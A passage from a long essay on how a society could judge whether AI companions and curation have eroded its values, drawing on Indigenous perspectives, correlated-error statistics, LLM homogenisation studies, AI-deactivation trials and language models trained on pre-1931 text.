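Indigenous organisations that make statements about AI mostly want a say in how companies and governments build and use it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous scholars and advocates, published principles in 2019 under which communities should benefit from data about them and have authority over it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected hundreds of hours of speech recordings from volunteers and used them to build its own speech recognition system. It refused to sell the recordings to an outside company, and its leaders have compared technology firms' gathering of Indigenous data to the taking of land.

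The United Nations made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025. In its publicity, the UN mentioned hopes for AI, such as reviving endangered languages and mapping ancestral lands, and warned that systems designed without Indigenous people could repeat colonial patterns of exclusion.

These are claims to political standing. They concern AI's effects on Indigenous peoples, not whether the change in São Paulo or San Francisco is a loss. A people may want better speech recognition in its own language and have no opinion about American AI companions.

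One group did criticise the assumptions behind the technology. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which grew out of two workshops in Honolulu, brought together Indigenous scholars and artists from the Pacific and North America. Several thought that Western engineers wrongly treat machines as tools or slaves, and asked whether AI systems might belong in a network of kinship and mutual obligation. Indigenous thinkers would therefore not necessarily side with the friendless country's grandparents. These contributors might object less to the widower's affection for his companion than to his owing it nothing. They also stressed that there is no single Indigenous view. Many of them worked at universities and with computers, so they were not an unexposed group.

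Enoque Marubo called the idea that his people should stay offline "primitive" and said it ignored their right to decide their own future. The less-exposed communities that researchers would like to consult have not agreed to serve as a comparison group.

### Who has asked them?

Across these sources, people complain that others care more for goods than for one another, or that families no longer talk. These similarities may not reflect independent judgments. The complaint about goods also appears in *The Papalagi*, a European fabrication, which shows that European readers enjoyed such complaints. Publishers and translators also chose which speakers to print, and might have passed over speakers who admired the other society's goods. The resemblance between Sagard's Wendat and Kopenawa is stronger evidence, since neither had heard of the other, but it concerns beggars and rich neighbours, not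 what people watch in the evening.

The French essayist Michel de Montaigne describes an early case in which someone asked three Brazilian men visiting Rouen in 1562 what had surprised them most. They mentioned that strong, bearded soldiers obeyed a child, the twelve-year-old King Charles IX, and that the starving did not seize the rich by the throat or burn down their houses. Montaigne says they named a third thing, which he had forgotten, and he complains about his interpreter.

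Reporters today usually ask less-exposed communities about themselves. They asked the Marubo what the internet had done to them, and the Wengerds what the Amish were doing with AI. No one seems to have surveyed less-exposed people by describing a society before and after AI shaped it and asking whether it had lost anything. These communities have also had more urgent things to discuss. Kopenawa made his tapes because miners were destroying the forest, and Enoque wanted a way to call a helicopter.

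## Is the world converging until no outsiders are left?

Nobody seems to have asked less-exposed communities whether another society has lost something, and the chance to ask may not last. Suppose the friendless country's companions sell well abroad. Fifty years later every country has them, and few people anywhere have a close friend. A citizen who doubts the change asks foreigners about it and finds them as content as her neighbours. Sen's advice to consult distant observers doesn't help her, because everyone has now changed. Without anyone being excluded, the judging has become closed again in his sense.

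Outsiders lose most of their usefulness as judges of another society's value drift well before the world becomes completely uniform.

### Ten judges who count as two

Suppose ten communities each rate the friendless country's loss from 0 to 10, and each rating is somewhat wrong. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in the average. But if all ten have watched the same drama series about a charming companion, they will tend to err in the same direction, and the average will be wrong too.

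Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If *n* judges are equally reliable and each pair's errors correlate at *r*, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent judges. Their average is therefore only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. This is the effective number of judges.

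| Correlation of errors | 5 communities count as | 10 count as | 100 count as | Limit, however many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between communities reduces the value of a sample of ten by nearly half. At 0.5, a hundred communities provide no more evidence than two unrelated ones, so a researcher would do better to look for a second community with a different history than to visit ninety-eight more of the same kind.

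The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for yes-or-no verdicts. In the earlier example, seven independent verdicts of "loss" raised the probability of a loss above 0.95. If the judges' errors are correlated at 0.5, the seven count as 1.75 independent judges, and their verdicts raise the probability to roughly 0.69.

The formula also leaves out any bias that all judges share on every question. If every community has become one point more favourable to companions, the average will be one point too favourable no matter how many communities take part.

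### How shared models could tie judges together

AI systems are an extreme case of correlated judges. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a language model bet against one another on factual questions. Their errors correlated at 0.70, making the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2 percent), and forty copies did no better than ten. Errors were less correlated between different companies' models, at 0.40, so ten of those would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

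Much of the correlation came from preference optimization, a stage of training that pushes a model towards the answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have inflated the figures.

On real forecasting questions, switching companies may help even less. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Villages that asked different companies' chatbots about the friendless country might therefore get much the same mistakes.

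A village can take on errors like these without using a companion or chatbot, for example if its radio station uses a model to summarise foreign news. Researchers may also create the correlation themselves by having one model translate all ten communities' interviews, because a word that the model mistranslates will be wrong in every verdict.

But judges may also make the same mistakes without influencing one another. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models can agree more than chance predicts because both fail on the hard questions. How much agreement is too much depends on the baseline. Ten villages might all misjudge companions because companions are hard to understand without having one. Their errors would still not cancel out, but the remedy would be to explain companions better rather than to have the villages share fewer feeds.

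It is also unclear how readily people adopt models' errors. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions open before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth, and after allowing for this Spiro found no significant influence. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. People in a village with no experience of AI companions might have more reason to do so.

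### Have national values been converging?

The best evidence suggests that countries' values diverged over the four decades before chatbots became popular. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) used the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries, to compare answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 values, they measured how far apart the national averages were in each survey round, and found that the averages had moved apart on 27.

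The spread in views on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141 percent. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. The widest gaps opened between rich Western countries and everyone else, but wealth alone doesn't explain them. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, yet the gap between their views on homosexuality grew by half.

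This divergence helps anyone looking for outsiders, but countries in the same region became more alike, so ten neighbouring countries may amount to very few independent judges. The divergence also slowed. In 33 countries with data from each of the last three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

These figures are a reasonable baseline for the effects of chatbots, since the survey's seventh round was essentially over when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They are not a baseline for AI curation as a whole, because recommendation feeds had been spreading for more than a decade by then. The slowdown may be related to those feeds or to many other things that happened in the same years. An eighth round, scheduled for 2024 to 2026, could show whether national averages have started to converge. It could still miss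 the change in the friendless country, since countries' views on divorce and obedience can keep diverging while people in all of them stop confiding in other people.

### What AI has made more alike so far

Most research on AI and sameness is about language. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half of each group, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

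Indian and American texts had an average similarity of 0.48 without the AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means identical. A program guessed the writer's country correctly for 90.6 percent of the texts written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the emails, which contained no telltale dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 percent to 60 percent. The Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the reverse. One Indian writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth".

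However, AI had supplied about half the text in the Indians' assisted essays, so some of the similarity was between passages the AI had written. Nobody knows whether the second writer cared less about Laxmi. The researchers gave participants a short values survey to confirm that the two nationalities differed, but they didn't use it to check whether the suggestions had changed anyone's values.

Speech is better evidence of what people have absorbed, because nobody can accept suggested wording while talking. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the players described new pictures for a future human partner. They used the chatbot's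 word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The same researchers later extended their work to 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted podcasts, running to April 2026. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve", a word early ChatGPT overused, rose to about 44 percent above the level they estimated for a world without ChatGPT. Then people began to joke about the word as a sign of AI writing, OpenAI's newer models stopped overusing it, and its use fell to 15 percent below that level. "Meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), which also examined unscripted speech, found a more moderate convergence and no significant rise in "delve", and cautions that nobody can be certain AI caused the changes.

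So people can resist an influence once they recognise it, and the word "delve" was easy to recognise. A gradual change in what people expect of a friend would be harder to notice and therefore harder to resist.

Sameness is not inevitable either. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes an analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that pooled 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant homogenising effect of AI use. In the student essays examined in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), giving the same model different instructions could increase diversity instead. Most studies of this kind cover a single session or a limited sample, as *Technohybridism* (2026) notes, so they provide little evidence about what happens over thirty years.

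Similar style is weak evidence of similar values. Two villages could both use typical chatbot words like "delve" when discussing AI companions and still reach opposite conclusions. If all ten communities polish their written verdicts with the same chatbot, a researcher may mistake the resulting similarity for a sign that they copied one another. Different styles can also hide similar values. A companion may speak Quechua in one country and Welsh in another, with the right jokes and songs in each, while teaching users in both that friends are more trouble than they are worth.

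Two studies address values more directly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting changes, while *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift towards more personal priorities. Even lasting changes in individuals would not necessarily make societies more alike. If 80 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another value friendship highly, and the same influence lowers both figures by 20 points, the countries are still 40 points apart. But each has become a less independent, and therefore poorer, judge of the other.

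### When users hear their own opinions back

AI could also entrench whatever a population already believes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and the users take this as independent confirmation. This makes the users more confident, the model learns from their confidence, and the same evidence gets counted again.

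In their mathematical version, *N* − 1 people try to estimate some quantity and talk only to one AI system. The system gives each person's opinion a weight *a*, and each person gives the system's opinion a weight *b*, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If (*N* − 1)*ab* is greater than 1, the group is certain never to settle on the truth, however much evidence its members collect. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

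In this model, a person who ignored the AI system and relied only on her own observations would eventually reach the right answer, but no such person is left once everybody joins the loop. But real people also argue with each other and check facts. Qiu and colleagues accept that such forces counteract the loop, and don't know how strong they are.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in a year of real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT's models. The diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 and rose for the older GPT-3.5. It also turned downwards when new versions of the models came into use. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred. What people ask a chatbot about may also differ from what they value, since someone who stops asking about God may have had her question answered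 rather than lost her faith.

### Hanson's monoculture

Robin Hanson's worry about cultural drift doesn't depend on AI. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, he thinks competition between cultures used to do more to keep them adaptive than changes within each one. Thousands of small cultures tried different ways of living, and famine, war and disease eliminated many that worked badly. Now there are far fewer cultures, and fewer disasters to test them. Hanson sees falling birth rates as a symptom of this. He writes in *Our Slapdash Cultural Change* that ancient societies could rely on variety and selection "to filter out their worst mistakes", whereas a modern change spreads everywhere before anyone can see its results.

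A global monoculture would remove the comparison groups as well as the outside judges. If one country in fifty gave up friendship and its people started dying younger, the other forty-nine might notice. If all fifty gave it up in the same decade, nobody would know whether the earlier deaths came from the loss of friendship or from something else, such as a change in diet.

Hanson expects some insular groups to outlast the rest, and mentions that the Amish and Mennonites double in number every twenty years. At that rate, the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America would number about 400 million in two centuries and 13 billion in three. If he is right, the world will not run out of outsiders, though they may be a narrow selection. The Amish and Mennonites both come from the sixteenth-century Anabaptist movement, so they would count as fewer than two independent judges, and if they became the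 majority, they would need outsiders to judge their own drift.

They would probably change long before then. A commenter on the summary expects that growing Amish and Mennonite populations would produce liberal groups that split off. The summary also raises the question of whose problem this is, since selection is supposed to replace one culture with another. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, just as Romans who loved theirs had reason to prevent its fall. He added that the collapse of a global culture would do damage everywhere. His reply gives a good reason for concern, but from an insider's point of view.

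In *Betrayed By Culture*, Hanson calls biological adaptation the most important objective standard available for rating cultures. One reader objected that the height of a culture's buildings is objective too, and that a man who doesn't want children need not care that he is failing by evolution's standard. The objection seems right that adaptation doesn't settle what is good. Survival matters to almost everyone, because a culture that dies out can't preserve anything it values, but other things matter too. The adaptation standard would have exposed a problem in the friendless country if companions stopped people having children, but not if people were lonely and still had large families.

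Another reader denied that people are "puppets" who accept whatever a clever essayist proposes, and thought open discussion tends to improve a society over time. That depends on whether the participants still bring different experience to it. Jackson and Medvedev's findings are also evidence against the idea that the world already has a single culture. But countries that disagree about divorce can still share the habits that worry Hanson, such as having few children.

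### When does agreement count as evidence?

If every country did come to approve of life without friends, somebody would surely treat that agreement as evidence that the view was right. The American philosopher Michael Huemer made a more careful version of this argument in 2016. He claimed that societies with different traditions have moved towards liberal values over the centuries, and that the best explanation is that those values are correct. Critics can answer that trade, wealth and Western power would have spread these values whether or not they were correct. The recent survey data also weaken his premise that different societies have moved this way, because average support for the liberal side hardly changed in Asia and Africa on the seven values that diverged most, including views on divorce and abortion.

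Agreement between countries is good evidence for a moral view when they would have been unlikely to agree if the view were wrong. Countries that reach the view by separate routes are like independent outsiders, and each one makes the view more likely to be right. A country that merely copies another adds no evidence.

Agreement that has a common cause can still be evidence for a view, provided the cause wouldn't have produced the same agreement if the view were false. Most governments rely on the same body of research when they accept that smoking causes lung cancer, and they are right to, because that research would have come out differently if smoking were harmless.

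Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750 and is illegal almost everywhere now, but countries did not all reach that judgment independently. Britain used its navy and treaties to press other states to end the slave trade, and several countries abolished slavery mainly to satisfy foreign powers. An empire with different opinions could have used similar pressure to spread them.

But some opposition to slavery arose independently. Enslaved people in Haiti didn't need British campaigners to show them what was wrong with slavery before they rose up in 1791 and won their freedom. In AD 9 the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves, though his ban lasted only a few years and he also wanted to weaken rich landowners. The best witnesses had lived both enslaved and free. Frederick Douglass was born into slavery in Maryland and escaped, while Solomon Northup was born free in New York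 and kidnapped into slavery in Louisiana. They experienced slavery and freedom in opposite orders but both condemned slavery, so habit can't explain their agreement. Their accounts would be strong evidence even if only one country had ever abolished slavery.

Suppose people in thirty countries have given up friendship and say they are glad. If they all use AI companions from the same three companies, and feeds that promote whatever holds their attention, they would probably say they were glad whether or not they had lost anything. Approval from the other twenty-nine countries would then add very little to approval from the first. It would be stronger evidence if people in some of the countries had used companions designed to send them out to see their friends, and had lost interest in friends anyway.

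AI systems could also spread a good argument. Suppose parents in thirty countries stopped hitting their children because chatbots had explained the research on the effects of hitting. The common cause would not count against the change, provided the chatbots would have given different advice if the research had found the opposite. Researchers could partly check this by giving the chatbots invented studies with opposite results and seeing whether the advice changed.

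A country that reversed its view would deserve particular attention. If one of the thirty went back to friendship after twenty years, while its people still had the same companions and feeds, the shared cause couldn't easily explain its verdict, because that cause would still have been pushing people away from friendship.

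## What could stand in for outsiders?

If a citizen of the friendless country can find no foreign society left to ask, she will have to look for judges in her own. She could persuade some neighbours to give up their companions for a while. She could also talk to the oldest people she knows, read what her grandparents wrote, or question a language model trained only on books from their time. These judgments, like a foreigner's, have to be independent of the change and based on some understanding of it.

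### A few weeks away

The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They first asked people how much money this would take, then randomly chose who would deactivate from the roughly 60 percent who would accept $102 or less. According to *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They became slightly happier and knew less about the news.

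Participants wanted an average of $180 to stay off Facebook for a month. The American Economic Association reports that a month away lowered the value they placed on it by $14 to $18, about a tenth. They also said they missed it. The comparison left out the people who valued Facebook most, because they asked for too much money.

People may want to keep something and still wish that nobody had it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students, using real money. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on, then how much if the other participants at the same university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked about deactivating every participant's account, including the student's own.

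| Arrangement | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Deactivate when the others have been asked to as well | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Deactivate everyone taking part | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, leave the platform. They most often said they stayed because they feared missing out. When the researchers asked another group about map apps, people on average wanted everyone to keep them, so hostility to technology companies alone does not explain the results.

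These students had not gone without anything, but they judged against their own habits, so their verdict is hard to dismiss as self-endorsement. The same question would be worth asking in the friendless country, especially early. In the tenth year, a citizen may keep a companion mainly because his friends have stopped answering, and he might pay to have everyone give up their companions. By the thirtieth year, few people would want that, so asking would no longer reveal anything.

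Two later trials studied people living without a technology. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks but left calls and texts working. Half were to start at once and half two weeks later. Well-being, mental health and attention improved, and people spent more time socialising in person. Yet only about a quarter of the volunteers kept the block on for at least 10 of the 14 days. In the group that started first, daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161, then rose to 265 when the block ended. The trial's main outcomes did not include how much people valued mobile internet, but their behaviour suggests that most still wanted it.

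The trial closest to the friendless country concerns AI itself. In early summer 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one, using a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company. Even so, those who stopped for two weeks saw more people face to face and became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference persisted two weeks after the trial and was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer.

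Some participants said they had asked other people for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. The widower's first request to his companion was for a soup recipe, and this evidence suggests that even that request may have replaced a phone call to someone. But 42 percent of the comments about social life described little or no change, and the trial found no significant effect on people's mood. More people dropped out of the one-day group than the two-week group, which could have biased the results, although correcting for this gave similar estimates.

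Zhao and colleagues measured loneliness, habits and well-being, but do not report whether people valued AI less afterwards. Participants who had stopped using AI for two weeks said, two weeks later, that they were using it less than the other participants. The usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. The records may have been too few or too noisy to show one, or participants may have overestimated how much they had changed.

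A smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shows how someone can remember an old standard without returning to it. The researchers had ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, most of them students, work without the models for four days. Several felt that their work was their own again, but they also thought using the models had become unavoidable. After his four days, one engineering student recalled that he "used to think using LLMs was cheating" and said he now thought that abstainers only hurt themselves.

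A short absence mostly removes the tool and leaves in place the other things that support the values that grew up around it. Suppose the widower gives up his companion for two weeks in the thirtieth year. Zhao's participants could call a sister who was used to such calls, but he has nobody to call. His neighbours are at home with their own companions, and the stories on his screen still make friendship look tiresome. He will probably conclude that life without a companion is lonely, and he will be right about those two weeks. He would need years, and other people, to learn what friendship was like.

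Losing a tool also differs from never having had one. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* describes experiments in which some people had a chatbot's help for the first half of a test and then lost it. They then got far fewer answers right, and many gave up on questions. So abstainers know the change from experience but have little independence from it, and two weeks of abstaining adds only a little. People who have spent years in both kinds of society, such as migrants and returnees, are better placed to judge the change.

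### People old enough to remember

An older person has known the earlier values for much longer than two weeks. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, Hanson lists changes he has seen in his lifetime, including more demanding standards for parents, later marriage, and a decline in religion and patriotism. He says these changes especially shock people who remember being taught different values. He writes that neither the old values nor the new came with detailed justifications, and that people his age knew the arguments for the new ones decades ago and rejected them.

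That testimony is useful for understanding how a change happened. If people adopted new values without hearing any new argument or learning any new fact, the change looks more like drift. But they may have been wrong to reject the arguments when they first heard them. Many of the arguments against slavery, for example, were old by the time they prevailed.

Hanson thinks people in his position can secretly keep the old values, abandon both the old values and the new ones, or trust that the elites who promoted the new ones had good reasons. This choice affects how useful older people are as judges. Those who kept the old values will give the same predictable verdict as the grandparents, but anyone who has come to accept the new values is no longer independent. For example, if the oldest citizens now find friendship tiring too, they may mainly remember their friends borrowing things.

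People also remember their own past opinions poorly. The political scientist Gregory Markus compared Americans' answers to political questions in 1973 with what they remembered of those answers in 1982. He reported in 1986 that their memories were closer to their views in 1982 than to their original answers.

Complaints that people have got worse are also very common. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have done so for at least 70 years. Yet when surveys asked people how their contemporaries behaved, the answers stayed much the same over the decades. Suppose that 75 in 100 old people would call a society worse after a real loss, and 70 in 100 would do so without one. If we initially thought a loss was 50 percent likely, one such complaint would raise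 that probability to just under 52 percent.

A researcher would do better to ask old people for facts, such as who came when their mother died or how many evenings a month they spent in someone else's kitchen. A woman who is glad to be rid of her friends can answer these questions as well as one who misses them. The interviews have to start early, because someone who was 20 when the companions arrived will be 50 after 30 years and 100 after 80 years.

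### Writing down in advance what would count as a loss

Written records could stand in for outsiders because they stay the same when opinions change. Letters, sermons and surveys show what people valued, and fiction sometimes shows what they feared. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, talk through screens and find physical contact distasteful. Most of them are content, and Forster evidently expected his readers to find this horrible. This suggests that some educated people in 1909 would have judged a friendless country harshly.

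Judgments based on such records are as predictable as the grandparents' judgments. A society could learn more from its earlier values if it decided beforehand what result would count as a loss, much as researchers preregister an experiment by publishing their predictions and methods before they see the data. Before the companions arrived, citizens might have written: "We don't mind if people see their friends less often. We would mind if half of all adults had nobody to sit with them in hospital." Thirty years later the country could pass or fail that test, whereas everyone already knows how life without friends rates by the standards of V0.

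A good standard stated in advance is specific and concerns something that later citizens can still count. "People should remain close" is too vague, because users will say they are close to their AI companions. The standard should also come from people who have not yet been much affected. The margins that Sahoo wants citizen assemblies to set would be stated in advance, but if AI curation has already shaped the assembly members, the margins will reflect the expectations they have acquired.

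Even a clear standard can be a bad one. A Jamaican planter might have written in 1830 that a collapse in sugar production would prove abolition a mistake. Production did fall sharply after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to work their own land. By his standard, abolition would have counted as a mistake, though it was not one.

Later generations may also have good reason to stop minding a change. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. He had a point, since few literate people can now recite an epic, but hardly anyone would give up writing to regain that skill. So when a society fails an old test, that should reopen the question of whether there was a loss, but it doesn't settle it.

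Philosophers have argued over a similar conflict in one person's life. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed very happy. He thought that if she had earlier signed a document refusing life-prolonging treatment, doctors should follow it, because she would have signed it while she could still judge her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should put the present patient's interests first. Under Dworkin's argument, the friendless country's ancestors would have less authority than the younger Margo, because the present citizens can still judge their own lives as a whole. Those citizens could consider the ancestors' document as evidence without having to follow it.

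### Language models that stop in 1913

Old documents contain no answers to questions about companions, but some researchers hope that language models trained on such documents can provide them. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, then usually train it further to answer questions. If all the text is old, the model should have no information about later events.

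*ProgressGym* (2024) used nine centuries of text and 18 historical models. Its developers made the models by training a modern one, Meta's Llama 3, further on each century's writing. They wanted AI systems to learn how human morals progress and to anticipate the next steps. But a system that learns the direction in which values have moved and continues it could treat the decline of friendship as one more improvement.

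Starting from a modern model also leaves modern knowledge inside it. Instructing a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 does not reliably remove later knowledge either, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. Other teams have therefore trained models from scratch. In 2025, economic historians introduced Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

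Modern text gets into these models in several ways:

- **Wrong dates.** Libraries sometimes catalogue a modern edition under the year of the original.
- **Later additions.** Old books carry new introductions, footnotes, library stamps and notices such as "Digitized by Google".
- **Transcription.** The newest software for turning scanned pages into text sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software avoids this but garbles words, and Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70 percent.
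- **Training to converse.** Developers often use modern AI systems to write practice questions or grade answers.

Talkie has a cut-off at the end of 1930, but it produces some correct details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its developers took their first examples of good answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works. They then used Anthropic's Claude to grade its replies, and a smaller version began to answer in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots. Luo and colleagues were stricter with the examples that taught TypewriterLM to answer questions, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of common ones such as "the". Claude still wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked.

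A leak that concerns only Roosevelt would hardly affect a judgment about friendship. A modern grader's preference for warm, balanced and accommodating answers would affect it much more, and is harder to detect than an answer that names the wrong president.

The models also represent a narrow group of writers. Books from Harvard Library's collections supply 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's training text. Trial records from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, include the speech of servants and pickpockets, but they supply only 0.07 percent. Most people in the nineteenth century published nothing, and many could not write. A model trained on these books may imitate what a clergyman wrote about friendship well, but what a laundress thought of it poorly. Models in other languages help a little. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before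 1918, but that text also came from people who wrote.

The models do quite well on independence, since nothing written in 1913 was shaped by AI curation. They do badly on understanding, because nobody in 1913 had seen an AI companion. The researcher has to describe one in the question, and the answer may depend heavily on whether she calls it a machine, a servant or a talking book.

The answer will also be an imitation, not a considered judgment. SourceForge's *History LLMs* presents the Ranke models as "aggregate witnesses" to the written culture of their time. But a human witness can hear about the widower, imagine his evenings and change her mind, while a model's output shows what kind of reply was likely in its training text. If it condemns companions in 80 answers out of 100, that doesn't mean Edwardians would have been 80 percent sure, or that any of them had thought about it. Better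 imitation would not solve this, because an answer can sound exactly like 1913 without containing any thought about the question. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced period style much better than a modern one, though its text was less coherent.

Asking a hundred copies of the model adds almost nothing, since copies share most of their errors. Even a perfect model of 1913 would only add one more ancestor's view. Researchers could learn more by using these models as comparison groups. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, a financial forecasting model with a separate version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Each version was trained only on text available by that year. A researcher could give every version the same unfinished sentence about a friend in trouble and see when the continuations began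 to change. The result would describe changes in writing, including some AI-written text in the final years, and she would still have to find out whether people had changed too.

### Keeping some people unexposed

None of these substitutes is as independent as a living community that never took up companions. If such communities are disappearing, someone may propose to preserve a few.

Governments already keep outsiders away from some peoples. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency used to send expeditions to contact isolated groups, and many of the people they contacted soon died of influenza, measles and other diseases. After a road reached the Panará in 1973, their number fell from several hundred to 79 in about two years. In 1987 the agency adopted a policy of no contact. It monitors the territories of isolated groups, tries to keep loggers and miners out, and in principle lets the groups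 decide whether to approach outsiders. Peru and India have similar policies for some groups.

The policy rests on two reasons, that contact kills and that these peoples appear to have chosen to avoid it. The second is disputed. In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* that many isolated groups hide because they fear attack, not because they like isolation, and that such small populations are unlikely to survive. They recommended planned contact, with doctors present. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, replied that such plans have gone wrong too often and that the decision belongs to the people concerned. Both sides argue about what is good for the isolated groups, and neither proposes keeping them isolated so that other societies have someone to compare themselves with.

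Hezel (2005), an American Jesuit who had spent decades in Micronesia, explains what is wrong with that proposal in *Loss of Culture*. He writes that the Pacific Islands "are not a living museum for the entertainment and edification of outsiders". French and Russian naval captains were already mourning the loss of the islands' cultures in the early nineteenth century, and visitors have done so ever since. He points out that Americans do not agonise over their culture whenever someone extends a water pipe to a village. Enoque Marubo objected in much the same way to the idea that his people should stay offline.

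Hezel also thinks a culture survives as long as its people do. This definition makes loss almost impossible, but a people can survive and still lose something it valued. His objection to the museum does not depend on this definition. He argues that islanders have their own future to deal with, and that other people's need for a comparison does not oblige islanders to stay as they are.

Calling a people a control group makes matters worse. People in a drug trial's control group agree to take part, can leave, and often get the treatment later if it works. Castelo and colleagues' second group waited only two weeks for its turn. A village kept offline for fifty years would have none of these protections. Its people would go without quick rescue after a snake bite so that a richer society could do its research. In the Tuskegee study, from 1932 to 1972, American health officials left Black men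 with syphilis untreated to observe the disease, even after penicillin became available.

A government can instead protect people's choice to abstain by keeping clinics, banks and schools usable without a phone, letting a village refuse an antenna, and stopping companies from putting companions into the village's classrooms. The choice is protected only if people can change their minds, so the government must allow the antenna if the village votes for one next year. A government that has simply neglected to connect a poor region isn't protecting anyone's choice, even if it claims to be preserving traditional culture. Payment is harder to judge, because a poor family may be unable to refuse a sum that a rich one could easily decline.

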